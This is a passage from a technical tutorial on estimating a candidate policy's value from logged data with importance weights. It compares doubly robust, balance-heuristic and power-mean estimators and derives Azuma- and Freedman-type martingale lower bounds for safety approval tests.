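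Doubly robust terms can be negative, unlike plain weighted returns. With the constant 0.8, a failure after "new" in batch one scores $0.8 - 6 \times 0.8 = -4$. Some bounds need a known lower limit on each term, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the model's prediction at $k_t/W_t$, which keeps every term at or above $-k_t$. Setting $k_t$ to zero gives the plain weighted return. In their simulations, a larger $k_t$ gave narrower intervals after many episodes but wider ones at the start.

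### The balance heuristic looks into the future

With several behavior policies, one can divide by a mixture of all of them instead of by the policy that actually ran. If policy $l$ collected $n_l$ of the $n$ episodes, the balance heuristic assigns an action the weight

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_l (n_l/n)\, b_l(a \mid x)}.$$

If any of the policies took an action often, that action can no longer get a huge weight. In the running example with an approved second policy, the mixture takes "new" with probability 0.3, so "new" has weight 2 and "usual" has weight 0.57 in both batches. If the policies had been fixed in advance, the standard error over both batches would be 0.016, compared with 0.027 for plain weights. LLorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, use "optimal" mainly to mean minimum variance, and by that measure the balance heuristic is close to the best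 available.

With fixed policies, the terms from batch one average 0.54 and those from batch two average 1.10. Neither average equals the correct value, 0.82, but their mean does because the two errors cancel. The errors need not cancel when the results of batch one decide which policy collects batch two.

Two episodes are enough to show this exactly. There are two actions, and the reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The first policy picks action 1 half the time. The second policy picks action 1 with probability 0.1 if the first episode took action 1, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. The candidate policy picks action 1 half the time, so its value is 1/2.

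Suppose the first episode took action 1. The mixture then gives action 1 a probability of $(0.5+0.1)/2 = 0.3$, so action 1 has a weight of $0.5/0.3 = 5/3$. On average, 1.1 of the two episodes take action 1, so the estimate averages $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac53 \times 1.1 = 11/12$. If the first episode took action 2, the weight is 1, an average of 0.5 episodes take action 1, and the estimate averages 1/4. Plain weights divide by 0.5 in the first episode and by 0.1 or 0.5 in the second, depending on the first action.

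| First episode | Second policy's chance of action 1 | Average with balance heuristic | Average with plain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (probability 1/2) | 0.1 | 11/12 | ½ (1 + 0.1 × 5) = 3/4 |
| Action 2 (probability 1/2) | 0.5 | 1/4 | ½ (0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/4 |
| Overall | | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The balance heuristic overestimates the candidate's value by 1/12, which is an error in the unsafe direction. A reward in the first episode makes the second policy avoid action 1, and this raises the weight on the reward already observed from 1 to 5/3. Repeating the experiment does not remove the bias. If an operator averaged this estimate over thousands of such pairs of episodes, the average would converge to 0.583, and the operator would approve the candidate against a threshold of 0.55.

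Montenegro and colleagues call this cross-time bias. They write that quantifying or controlling it seems to pose significant technical challenges, and they choose estimators that avoid it. The example is plausible because its second policy steers away from a treatment that has just been used, as many trials do on purpose to keep their groups balanced.

The balance heuristic can also underestimate the return. In the running example, approval tends to follow a batch with lucky "new" episodes, and it cuts their weight from 6 to 2. After an unlucky batch, the test fails and the weight stays at 6. By the same normal approximation, the balance heuristic then averages about 0.813 instead of 0.82. A loop that moves towards actions that did well will tend to produce underestimates, which is the safe direction, but an operator can't rely on this without knowing how the loop reacts in every case.

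This is an old problem in simulation. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) applied mixture weights to sampling distributions that adapt to earlier samples, but did not settle whether the method converges. *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2012) notes that the weights create long-memory dependence and a bias, and proves convergence for a slightly modified procedure. *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions* (2018) proves convergence for a variant that discards part of the data. These results hold as the number of samples goes to infinity, whereas a safety test needs a bound on the error for the data it has.

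Azize and Gaizi use a clipped balance heuristic in a safety check that runs a new policy only if a lower bound on cumulative reward stays close enough to that of a known baseline. They state the bound for independent samples from each of several given policies, but their algorithm chooses every policy from earlier results. Clipping does not remove this difficulty, which arises in the two-episode example even though no weight there is larger than 5/3. In their inventory experiment, the check kept performance near the baseline on average over 20 runs. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how often the bound fails.

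A small bias may not matter much when the goal is learning rather than certification. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, study plain and balance-heuristic weights in a widely used learning algorithm. Based on their theory, they recommend keeping the policies in the reuse window close to each other for both kinds of weights.

### A bounded weight that needs no later policy

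The power-mean correction of Montenegro and colleagues keeps weights bounded without using any later policy. It replaces the weight by

$$\left( \frac{1-\lambda}{W_t} + \lambda \right)^{-1} = \frac{W_t}{(1-\lambda) + \lambda W_t},$$

a harmonic mean of $W_t$ and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ it is the ordinary weight and with $\lambda = 1$ it is always 1. For values in between, it can never exceed $1/\lambda$. Cross-time bias does not arise, provided that $\lambda$ and the share given to each batch are constants. The method is also cheaper, because the balance heuristic has to evaluate every trajectory under every policy in the window and so requires storing all of them.

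The correction introduces a bias, and a safety test must account for its direction. Large weights shrink, but weights below 1 grow. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in batch one, the weight on "new" falls from 6 to 4 and the weight on "usual" rises from 0.444 to 0.471. The terms then average 0.66 instead of 0.82, which is safe because it underestimates the candidate's value. But if "usual" always succeeded and "new" never did, the corrected terms would average 0.42, above the candidate's value of 0.40. A test can either subtract a limit on this bias or use the smaller of the original and corrected weights, which keeps the cap of $1/\lambda$ and ensures that any bias is downward.

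Montenegro and colleagues use the first approach. They set $\lambda$ proportional to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so that the bias shrinks at the same rate as the random error. The constant depends on an upper bound on the mean squared weight. This bound is rarely known in practice, so they estimate it from data in their experiments. They acknowledge that this makes $\lambda$ random and complicates the analysis.

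The experiments measure learning speed. On Cart Pole, a simple balancing task, reusing the last eight batches cut the number of trajectories needed by a factor of about 6.5 to 7. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the correction beat plain weights, but the balance heuristic did about as well as the correction, so cross-time bias evidently did little harm there. Learning curves can't show whether that bias would push a borderline candidate over a threshold.

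### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_t W_t R_t}{\sum_t W_t}.$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is usually much smaller. But the total weight includes later episodes, so the share given to an early return depends on what happened afterwards.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe the same effect in an ordinary average. Their trial assigns two equally good treatments at random for the first half, then gives the better-looking one to 90% of the remaining subjects. The average outcome of each treatment is biased downward because a treatment that does badly early by chance gets few further subjects to bring its average back up, while one that does well by chance gets many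 that bring its average back down. The bias arises because the average divides by the number of subjects who received the treatment, which depends on the early outcomes. Dividing by a number fixed in advance would avoid it.

Weighted importance sampling is biased even when the data are independent. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the return, so its expected value is the behavior policy's value. The estimate for a candidate worse than the behavior policy is therefore too high on average. The bias shrinks quickly, and for the running candidate it is about 0.0003 after 1,000 episodes of batch one.

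A valid test can still use this estimator, because its error has a helpful form:

$$\hat v - v = \frac{\sum_t W_t (R_t - v)}{\sum_t W_t}.$$

The weights have conditional mean 1, so each term in the numerator has conditional mean $v - v = 0$, and the numerator is a martingale. If a martingale inequality shows that the numerator is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with the same probability

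$$v \ge \frac{\sum_t W_tR_t - \varepsilon}{\sum_t W_t}.$$

The division comes after the probability statement, so it doesn't matter that the denominator is random. Treating the estimate itself as an average of martingale terms, however, is not valid.

The table below compares the estimators on the 1,000 episodes of batch one, where the true value is 0.82. A single policy collected that batch, so the balance heuristic is the same as plain weighting there.

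| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error | Use in a martingale lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.82 | 0.052 | Direct |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.55 | 0.025 | Direct, if returns are non-negative |
| Power mean, λ = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.034 | After allowing for bias in either direction |
| Doubly robust, constant model 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.020 | Direct |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.82 | 0.020 | Only through its numerator |

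Doubly robust terms look like the best default for a test of this kind because they match the precision of weighted importance sampling and keep the martingale property. In the simulations in *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025), doubly robust intervals were substantially shorter than plainly weighted ones across the settings tried, and their coverage was generally closer to the intended level. Those intervals rely on large-sample approximations, so the comparison is stronger evidence for using doubly robust terms than for any particular bound.

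### Predictable weights on batches

Batches also differ in how much information they provide about the candidate, and an equal average ignores this. As shown in the previous section, averaging batches one and two equally nearly doubles the standard error with plain weights, from 0.014 for batch two alone to 0.027. Including old data with large weights can thus widen a bound. The best combination gives each batch a share proportional to one over its variance, here 7% for batch one and 93% for batch two. Its standard error is 0.0136, barely better than using batch two alone.

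These shares are right only if the test approved the second policy. If it did not, the first policy ran in both batches and the shares should be equal. An operator who adjusts the shares this way gives batch one a small share after good results and a large share after bad ones. By the normal approximation, the estimate then averages about 0.811. The same adjustment in a loop that reacts differently could push the average above 0.82.

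There are two sound ways to avoid this problem. The operator can fix the shares before collection starts. Fixed shares of 7% and 93% keep the estimate unbiased, but after a failed test its standard error is 0.048, compared with 0.037 for equal shares. Alternatively, the operator can choose a coefficient $h_t$ for each episode using only the history before it, such as the inverse of the variance expected under the current policy. Then $h_t(\Gamma_t - v)$ is a martingale difference, so the operator can bound the sum of these terms and divide by $\sum_t h_t$ at the end, as with weighted importance sampling.

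The variance is unknown, but we can compute a good proxy for it without the returns. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* shows that the variance of a doubly robust term is within constant factors of the expected value of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_t)^2/b_t(a \mid X_t)$, which is the mean squared weight. Setting $h_t$ to one over this quantity approximately minimizes the variance of the estimate. In the running example, with a perfect model, this gives batch one a 22% share, compared with the ideal 27%. Batch one's ideal share is larger with doubly robust terms because its large weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole returns.

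Much of the work on adaptive weighting aims instead for a statistic that follows a normal distribution in large samples. Hadad and colleagues explain why equal weights can fail to produce one. If a treatment looks good by chance early on, the experiment uses it often and estimates its value more precisely than if it had looked bad. Across repeated experiments, the errors are therefore a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which is not normal.

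Their remedy is to make the total variance the same in every run. For a single treatment that the experiment assigns with probability $e_t$, an episode with weight $h_t$ contributes variance roughly proportional to $h_t^2/e_t$. The method fixes the sum of these terms at 1, allots each episode a fraction of whatever remains, and gives the last episode the rest. The simplest schedule allots every episode the same amount, which gives $h_t = \sqrt{e_t/n}$ for $n$ episodes. A more refined schedule allots less to episodes with low $e_t$ when the treatment seems likely to be assigned more often later.

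In simulations with three treatments and up to 100,000 episodes, normal intervals around these estimates had roughly correct coverage, even when the worst treatment received only about 50 observations. Equal weights gave much wider intervals. Intervals based on finite-sample martingale bounds had higher coverage than required but were often wide.

The error rate of the narrower intervals approaches delta as the data grow, provided that assignment probabilities do not fall too fast, but it has no guaranteed bound at a given sample size. The normalized coefficients also depend on later policies, which introduces a bias that Hadad and colleagues show vanishes only in the limit. The 2021 paper on contextual bandits lets the coefficient vary with the situation, since overlap may improve for some patients while it gets worse for others. It then divides by a sum over all policies in that situation,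 including later ones, and its proof of normality requires stronger assumptions about how the policies evolve.

### What the log and the policies must provide

All these estimators depend on the logged probability of the chosen action, and a small error in it can do a lot of damage. Suppose the first policy's log records a probability of 0.1 for "new", but a fallback rule elsewhere in the system raises the real frequency to 0.12. The weight stays at 6 when it should be 5, and the weighted returns average

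$$0.12 \times 0.9 \times 6 + 0.88 \times 0.7 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 0.92,$$

which is 0.10 too high. The operator should therefore log the probability at the last point where anything can change the action, after filters, overrides and rounding. The average weight offers a partial check. It should be close to 1, and here it would be about 1.11, roughly two standard errors too high after 1,000 episodes.

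Some estimators need more than this one number per decision. The balance heuristic needs the chosen action's probability under every policy, not only the one that ran. The variance stand-in uses the probabilities of all actions, but the average squared weight in earlier episodes of the same policy can replace it. When only chosen-action probabilities are available, Zhan and colleagues suggest coefficients proportional to the exploration floor, which is the lowest probability the behavior policy gives to any action. If the floor is also unknown, they suggest equal coefficients.

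The other requirement is overlap, or coverage, which deterministic behavior policies violate. Missing overlap can only make the test stricter with plain weights, but it can make the test too lenient with some other estimators. Suppose again that the first policy never takes "new", so plain weights average 0.28, and that "new" always fails, so the candidate's true value is also 0.28. Weighted importance sampling gives about 0.70, because it in effect treats the unseen action as equal in value to the seen one. A doubly robust estimate with the constant model 0.8 averages $0.8 + 0.4 \times (0.7 - 0.8) = 0.76$, because no data correct the model's prediction for "new". The first estimate is just below the threshold of 0.72, and the second is above it.

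An exploration floor prevents this. If every behavior policy gives each action a probability of at least 0.05, no weight for a single decision can exceed 20. The floor can also fall over time, but not too quickly. Zhan and colleagues show that the worst-case error in learning a policy depends on the sum of the floors over all episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, a floor of $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds up to about 62 and a floor of $1/t$ to only 7.5. If the floor falls faster than $1/t$, the sum stays finite, and in the worst case no amount of further data will be enough.

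A lower limit on the probability of each action that holds in most situations may not be enough for a bound that uses the largest possible weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group. Nearly all the weights on the new treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000.

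## Bounding the error from ranges alone with Azuma's inequality

A lower confidence bound is the average weighted return minus a margin for bad luck. The simplest valid margin in an approval loop comes from the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which requires only the range in which each episode's weighted return must lie. This margin is often much wider than necessary, but the proof is short and later bounds reuse most of its steps.

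### What the inequality guarantees

Recall that $D_t = W_tR_t - v$ is the error of episode $t$, with mean zero given the history. Suppose that the history before each episode fixes two numbers $L_t$ and $U_t$ with $L_t \le D_t \le U_t$, and write $\rho_t = U_t - L_t$ for the range. Let $C$ be a number fixed before the first episode that counts. If the sum of the squared ranges can never exceed $C$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

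$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^n D_t \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{C}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v \ge \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n W_tR_t - \frac1n\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

The endpoints $L_t$ and $U_t$ depend on the unknown value $v$, but the range does not. If the largest possible weight in an episode is $w_t$, the weighted return lies between 0 and $w_t$, so $D_t$ lies between $-v$ and $w_t - v$, a range of $w_t$. In the running example, the range is 6 under the first policy and 1.2 under the second.

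*Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) states the inequality for terms whose ranges have predictable endpoints and a fixed maximum width, though the printed exponent is missing its minus sign. This version also covers terms with a negative conditional mean, so it applies to clipped weights.

### The proof, and the step that needed independence

The proof studies the exponential of the running error $S_t = D_1 + \dots + D_t$, because exponentials turn sums into products. Take any fixed $\beta > 0$. Hoeffding's lemma, applied conditionally, bounds the contribution of one episode:

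$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta D_t} \mid H_{t-1}\big] \le e^{\beta^2\rho_t^2/8}.$$

To see why, note that the exponential curve is convex, so between $L_t$ and $U_t$ it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing the curve by this line amounts to replacing $D_t$ by a variable that takes only the values $L_t$ and $U_t$. Its mean must still be zero, so it takes the upper value with probability $q = -L_t/\rho_t$. With $u = \beta\rho_t$, the logarithm of its expected exponential is

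$$h(u) = -qu + \ln(1 - q + qe^u).$$

Both $h$ and its first derivative are zero at $u=0$. The second derivative is the variance of a variable that is either 0 or 1, so it is at most 1/4. Therefore $h(u) \le u^2/8$, which proves the lemma. The history fixes $L_t$ and $U_t$, so they behave as constants throughout.

Next, define

$$Z_t = \exp\Big(\beta S_t - \frac{\beta^2}{8}\sum_{s=1}^t \rho_s^2\Big), \qquad Z_0 = 1.$$

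Each new episode multiplies $Z_{t-1}$ by $e^{\beta D_t - \beta^2\rho_t^2/8}$. By the lemma, this factor has mean at most 1 given the history, so $Z_t$ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value given the history is no higher than its present value. Since $Z_t$ starts at 1, its mean is at most 1 at every later time.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $1/a$. Whenever $S_n \ge \varepsilon$ and the squared ranges sum to at most $C$, $Z_n$ is at least $e^{\beta\varepsilon - \beta^2C/8}$, so the probability that both conditions hold is at most $e^{-\beta\varepsilon + \beta^2C/8}$. This bound is smallest at $\beta = 4\varepsilon/C$, where it equals $e^{-2\varepsilon^2/C}$.

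Hoeffding's original proof of 1963 used independence at one point, to write the expected exponential of the sum as a product of separate expectations. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) sets out the replacement, which conditions on everything before the last episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta S_n}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta S_{n-1}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta D_n}\mid H_{n-1}\big]\Big].$$

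The lemma bounds the inner expectation, and the same step applies to episode $n-1$ and so on back to the first. Each episode contributes the same factor as in the independent case, including the 1/8. For equal ranges, the margin therefore equals the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, report that Hoeffding noted the extension to martingales and that Azuma developed it in 1967.

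The proof requires each error to have mean zero given the past. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, warns that the average of dependent variables may never converge to its expectation. For example, if we flip a fair coin once and copy the result $n$ times, the expectation is 0.5, but the average is 0 or 1 however large $n$ is. The first copy determines all the others, so their errors do not have mean zero given the past.

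The copied coin is also a counterexample to the learning guarantees for arbitrary dependent data in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023). The paper gives a full and correct proof of the inequality for predictable ranges, following van de Geer, but makes a mistake when it derives the guarantees. The derivation measures how much a result can change when one observation changes and the others stay the same, but under dependence an early observation also changes what is likely to come later. Safety tests built on weighted returns avoid this problem because their error terms are already martingale differences.

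### A factor of two in the textbook form

Many texts assume $|D_t| \le B_t$ instead of an interval. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state this form for constants $B_t$ fixed in advance, with the margin for the sum

$$\sqrt{2\sum_t B_t^2 \ln(2/\delta)}.$$

An error between $-B_t$ and $B_t$ has range $2B_t$. Substituting this range into the interval form gives the same expression, apart from the 2 inside the logarithm, which accounts for bounding the error in both directions. The two forms differ when the interval is not centered on zero. For example, a weighted return between 0 and 1.2 has an error of range 1.2, but without knowledge of $v$ the only safe choice is $B_t = 1.2$, which allows for a range of 2.4 and so doubles the margin.

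The choice of form can change the outcome of a test. For the 1,000 episodes of batch two under the second policy, the interval form gives a margin of 0.046. The symmetric form gives 0.093 in its one-sided version and 0.103 in the version Chen and colleagues print. With a sample mean of 0.82, the lower bounds are 0.774, 0.727 and 0.717. Only the last is below the threshold of 0.72, so an operator who copies that textbook formula would reject a candidate that passes with either of the other bounds.

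### Ville's inequality: one error probability for all times

Markov's inequality bounds the chance that $Z_n$ is large at one chosen time $n$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the chance that it is ever large. For any non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1,

$$P(Z_t \ge a \text{ for some } t) \le \frac1a.$$

$Z_t$ is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler has at least 20 after the hundredth game is at most 5%. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20, however many games are played.

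*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a short proof in which the gambler stops playing on first reaching $a$. The stopped fortune is still a supermartingale, so its mean after any number of games $m$ is at most 1. If the original fortune reached $a$ by game $m$, the stopped fortune is at least $a$ at game $m$, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most $1/a$. Letting $m$ go to infinity gives the result. Howard and colleagues note that the inequality is often named after Doob, although Doob repeatedly acknowledged that Ville proved it first.

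Applying Ville's inequality to $Z_t$ with $a = 1/\delta$ and taking logarithms gives a stronger statement than Azuma's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ simultaneously,

$$S_t < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{8}\sum_{s=1}^t\rho_s^2.$$

The right side is a straight line in the sum of squared ranges. If that sum equals the $C$ for which the operator tuned $\beta$, the line gives Azuma's margin. At any other value, the bound is still valid but wider than if the operator had tuned $\beta$ for that value. Howard and colleagues show that a large family of classical inequalities extends to all times in this way, with no loss at the time for which the operator tuned the bound.

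### When approvals determine the ranges

In an approval loop, the sum of squared ranges is random. Before batch one, the running example has two possible sums. If the first safety test approves the second policy, the sum is $1{,}000 \times 36 + 1{,}000 \times 1.44 = 37{,}440$. If it does not, the first policy runs throughout and the sum is 72,000.

The proof covers this case, but what it bounds is the probability of a joint event:

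$$P\Big(S_n \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{t=1}^n\rho_t^2 \le C\Big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{C}\right).$$

An operator can therefore fix $C = 37{,}440$ in advance and accept the candidate only if the actual sum is at most $C$. The probability that the second policy runs and the bound is wrong is then at most 0.05. The probability that the bound is wrong given that the second policy runs can be higher. If the second policy runs 59% of the time, as in the earlier approximation, this conditional probability could be as high as $0.05/0.59 \approx 0.08$.

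The proof requires $C$ to be agreed before the data are in, so an operator cannot wait and set it to the sum that occurred. The best $\beta$ is $4\varepsilon/C$, so picking $C$ afterwards means picking $\beta$ afterwards too. For each fixed $\beta$ the process $Z_t$ has mean at most 1, but the largest of many such processes, chosen after seeing the data, can have a much higher mean.

This can fail badly, for example with a fair coin. Each flip adds or subtracts 1, so its range is 2, and after $t$ flips the margin computed from the ranges so far is $\sqrt{2t\ln 20}$. The operator starts checking after 100 flips and gives every later flip a coefficient of zero as soon as the total exceeds this margin. This is a legitimate predictable choice, and it freezes both the total and the sum of squared ranges. Without this rule, the total exceeds the margin at any one fixed time in about 0.7% of runs.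 By a normal approximation, an operator who uses the rule and checks up to flip 100,000 ends above the margin in about 14% of runs, nearly three times the permitted 5%.

With unlimited flips, it happens in every run. *On Refined Versions of the Azuma-Hoeffding Inequality with Applications in Information Theory* (2011) includes the law of the iterated logarithm, by which such a total keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$. This exceeds $\sqrt{2t\ln 20}$ only after some 485 million flips. A loop can produce a milder version of the same error by moving to a policy with small weights whenever the results so far look good. In the most familiar form of the error, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe, an analyst collects more data after an inconclusive interval, so the final sample size depends on the results.

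In the running example, reading off the sum afterwards can at most double the error probability, because only two sums are possible and each joint event has probability at most $\delta$. An operator can restore the guarantee by using $\delta/2$ for each sum, assuming the larger sum in every case, or fixing $\beta$ and using the straight line. The table gives the margins for the average over all 2,000 episodes.

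| Method | Margin if the second policy runs | Margin if the first continues |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only if the sum is at most 37,440 | 0.118 | No bound |
| Split delta between the two sums | 0.131 | 0.182 |
| Assume 72,000 in every case | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Line tuned to 37,440 | 0.118 | 0.173 |
| Line tuned to 72,000 | 0.125 | 0.164 |

The line is the best choice here. When tuned to 37,440, it matches the joint bound if the second policy runs and is still valid if that policy does not run. It also doesn't require listing the sums that might occur, which would be impractical in a long loop.

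A limit on each range is still necessary, and it must hold before the episode's situation is known. In the earlier example of a trial with weights of 5 for most patients and 1,000 for a small high-risk group, the range is 1,000 in every episode, even when a low-risk patient arrives. The operator can't use a range of 5 for that patient because the candidate does better for some kinds of patient than for others, so the error term no longer averages zero once the situation is known. A range of 1,000 requires 40,000 times as many episodes as a range of 5 for the same margin.

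### Why half the data give a better bound

Suppose now that the first test approved the second policy and that the average weighted return is exactly 0.82 in both batches. If the operator named the candidate before batch one, all 2,000 episodes may count. The margin is

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sqrt{\frac{37{,}440 \times \ln 20}{2}} = 0.118,$$

so the lower bound is 0.702 and the candidate fails. With batch two alone the margin is

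$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\sqrt{\frac{1{,}440 \times \ln 20}{2}} = 0.046,$$

and the lower bound of 0.774 passes comfortably. The operator can use 1,440 here without any of the precautions above, because the approval has already happened when batch two starts and the history fixes every range in it. The guarantee also holds conditionally: given the approval, the bound is wrong with probability at most 0.05.

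Batch one widens the margin because it accounts for 96% of the summed squared ranges. Adding it to batch two doubles the number of episodes, which alone would halve the margin, but it also multiplies the square root of that sum by 5.1, so the margin ends up about 2.5 times as wide. In a plain average, adding a batch of equal size narrows the bound only if its range is less than $\sqrt3$ times that of the existing batch, and here it is five times as large. Reducing the margin to 0.10, the largest at which this candidate can pass, takes 216 episodes from the second policy alone or 5,393 from the first alone.

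Predictable batch weights remove the harm but recover very little information. The best shares under Azuma's inequality are proportional to one over the squared range, about 4% for batch one and 96% for batch two, and they reduce the margin from 0.0464 to 0.0455. The operator can also split delta between the pooled and separate bounds, compute both, and keep the higher one. Batch two's lower bound is then 0.768, which still passes.

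Howard and colleagues include a sharper inequality for lopsided intervals. For an error between $-g$ and $h$, it replaces $\rho^2/4$ with $(h^2-g^2)/(2\ln(h/g))$ when $g < h$ and with $gh$ when $g \ge h$. Both expressions depend on $v$, but a test can evaluate them at the threshold, $v = 0.72$. The pooled average then has to reach 0.824 instead of 0.838, so 0.82 still falls just short.

Better estimators do not help much either. The doubly robust term with a constant prediction of 0.8 has a far smaller variance in batch one, but its possible values still span a range of 6, from −4 to 2, so Azuma's margin does not change. Longer episodes widen the margin. With two decisions per episode, the largest weight under the first policy is 36, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 194,000 episodes.

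The bound is loose because Hoeffding's lemma in effect assigns each error the largest variance its range permits, $\rho_t^2/4$. An error has that variance only if it equals each endpoint of its interval half the time. Under the second policy, the lemma's variance of 0.36 is fairly close to the actual 0.20. Under the first policy, the weighted return equals 6 in only 9% of episodes, so the lemma allows for a variance of 9 when the actual variance is 2.69. Freedman's inequality replaces most of this worst-case allowance with the conditional variance.

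## Using conditional variance with Freedman's inequality

Importance weights cannot vary as much as Azuma's inequality allows. A weight averages 1 given the history, so large weights must be rare. If $w$ is the largest possible weight, then $W_t^2 \le wW_t$, so the mean squared weight given the history is at most $w$, and so is the variance. Azuma's inequality in effect allows for a variance of $w^2/4$. If the largest weight is 1,000, this is 250,000, while the actual variance is at most 1,000.

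The bound in Freedman's inequality (1975) depends mainly on the conditional variance. The largest possible error affects only a correction term, which shrinks faster than the variance term as data accumulate.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $V_t = \sum_{s=1}^t \mathbb{E}[D_s^2 \mid H_{s-1}]$ be the sum of the conditional variances up to episode $t$. Suppose that no error exceeds a fixed cap $M$, and let $C$ be a number fixed before the first episode that counts. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

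$$P\big(S_t \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ V_t \le C \ \text{ for some } t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(C + M\varepsilon/3)}\right).$$

In *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, Tropp (2011) states the result in this form and notes that it reduces to Bernstein's inequality when the data are independent. The term $M\varepsilon/3$ is slightly better than the one in Freedman's own paper, according to *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024).

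The proof follows the same route as Azuma's, with a different bound on the exponential of one error. The function $g(x) = (e^x - 1 - x)/x^2$ increases with $x$. Since $D_t \le M$, it follows that $g(\beta D_t) \le g(\beta M)$ for any $\beta > 0$, which rearranges to

$$e^{\beta D_t} \le 1 + \beta D_t + \beta^2 D_t^2\, g(\beta M).$$

Given the history, the middle term averages zero. Because $1 + x \le e^x$, this leaves

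$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta D_t} \mid H_{t-1}\big] \le \exp\!\big(\beta^2 g(\beta M)\, \mathbb{E}[D_t^2 \mid H_{t-1}]\big).$$

A power series turns $g$ into something simpler. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality*, a blog post that works through the proof, uses the fact that $(k+2)! \ge 2 \cdot 3^k$ to show that $g(x) \le 1/(2(1 - x/3))$ for $x$ between 0 and 3. The process

$$Z_t = \exp\!\left(\beta S_t - \frac{\beta^2 V_t}{2(1 - \beta M/3)}\right)$$

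is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1. Writing $L = \ln(1/\delta)$, Ville's inequality implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$,

$$S_t < \frac{L}{\beta} + \frac{\beta V_t}{2(1-\beta M/3)}.$$

Applying the same argument to the event in Freedman's inequality, with $\beta = \varepsilon/(C + M\varepsilon/3)$, gives the stated probability. As the post points out, some papers add a union bound over time, which widens the margin unnecessarily because the result already covers all times.

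### From the inequality to a lower bound

To get a margin for a given delta, choose $\beta$ so that the line is as low as possible at $V_t = C$. This happens when $1/\beta = \sqrt{C/(2L)} + M/3$, and the line becomes

$$S_t < \sqrt{\frac{CL}{2}}\left(1 + \frac{V_t}{C}\right) + \frac{ML}{3}.$$

If the history guarantees that $V_n \le C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$v \ge \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n W_tR_t - \frac1n\left(\sqrt{2CL} + \frac{ML}{3}\right).$$

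*Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales* (Fan, Grama and Liu, 2011) obtains the same margin from a sharper inequality. When $C$ grows in proportion to $n$, the first term of the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the second like $1/n$.

The proof uses an upper limit on each error but no lower limit. This is enough for a safety test, which approves a bad candidate only if the estimate is too high. Large negative errors affect the bound only through the variance. For example, a doubly robust term of −4 widened the range in Azuma's inequality but leaves the cap $M$ unchanged. For an upper bound on a candidate's value, the relevant error is $-D_t = v - W_tR_t$, which is at most 1 however large the weights are.

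### Bounding the variance without knowing the outcomes

The conditional variance of a weighted return depends on the success chances, which the operator does not know. But returns lie between 0 and 1, so the variance is at most the mean squared weight:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_tR_t \mid H_{t-1}) \le \mathbb{E}[W_t^2R_t^2 \mid H_{t-1}] \le \mathbb{E}[W_t^2 \mid H_{t-1}] = \sum_x P(x)\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{b_t(a \mid x)}.$$

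The right-hand side contains no outcomes. In the running example, where the situation is always the same, the operator can compute the bound exactly from the two policies. It is 3.78 under the first policy and 1.04 under the second.

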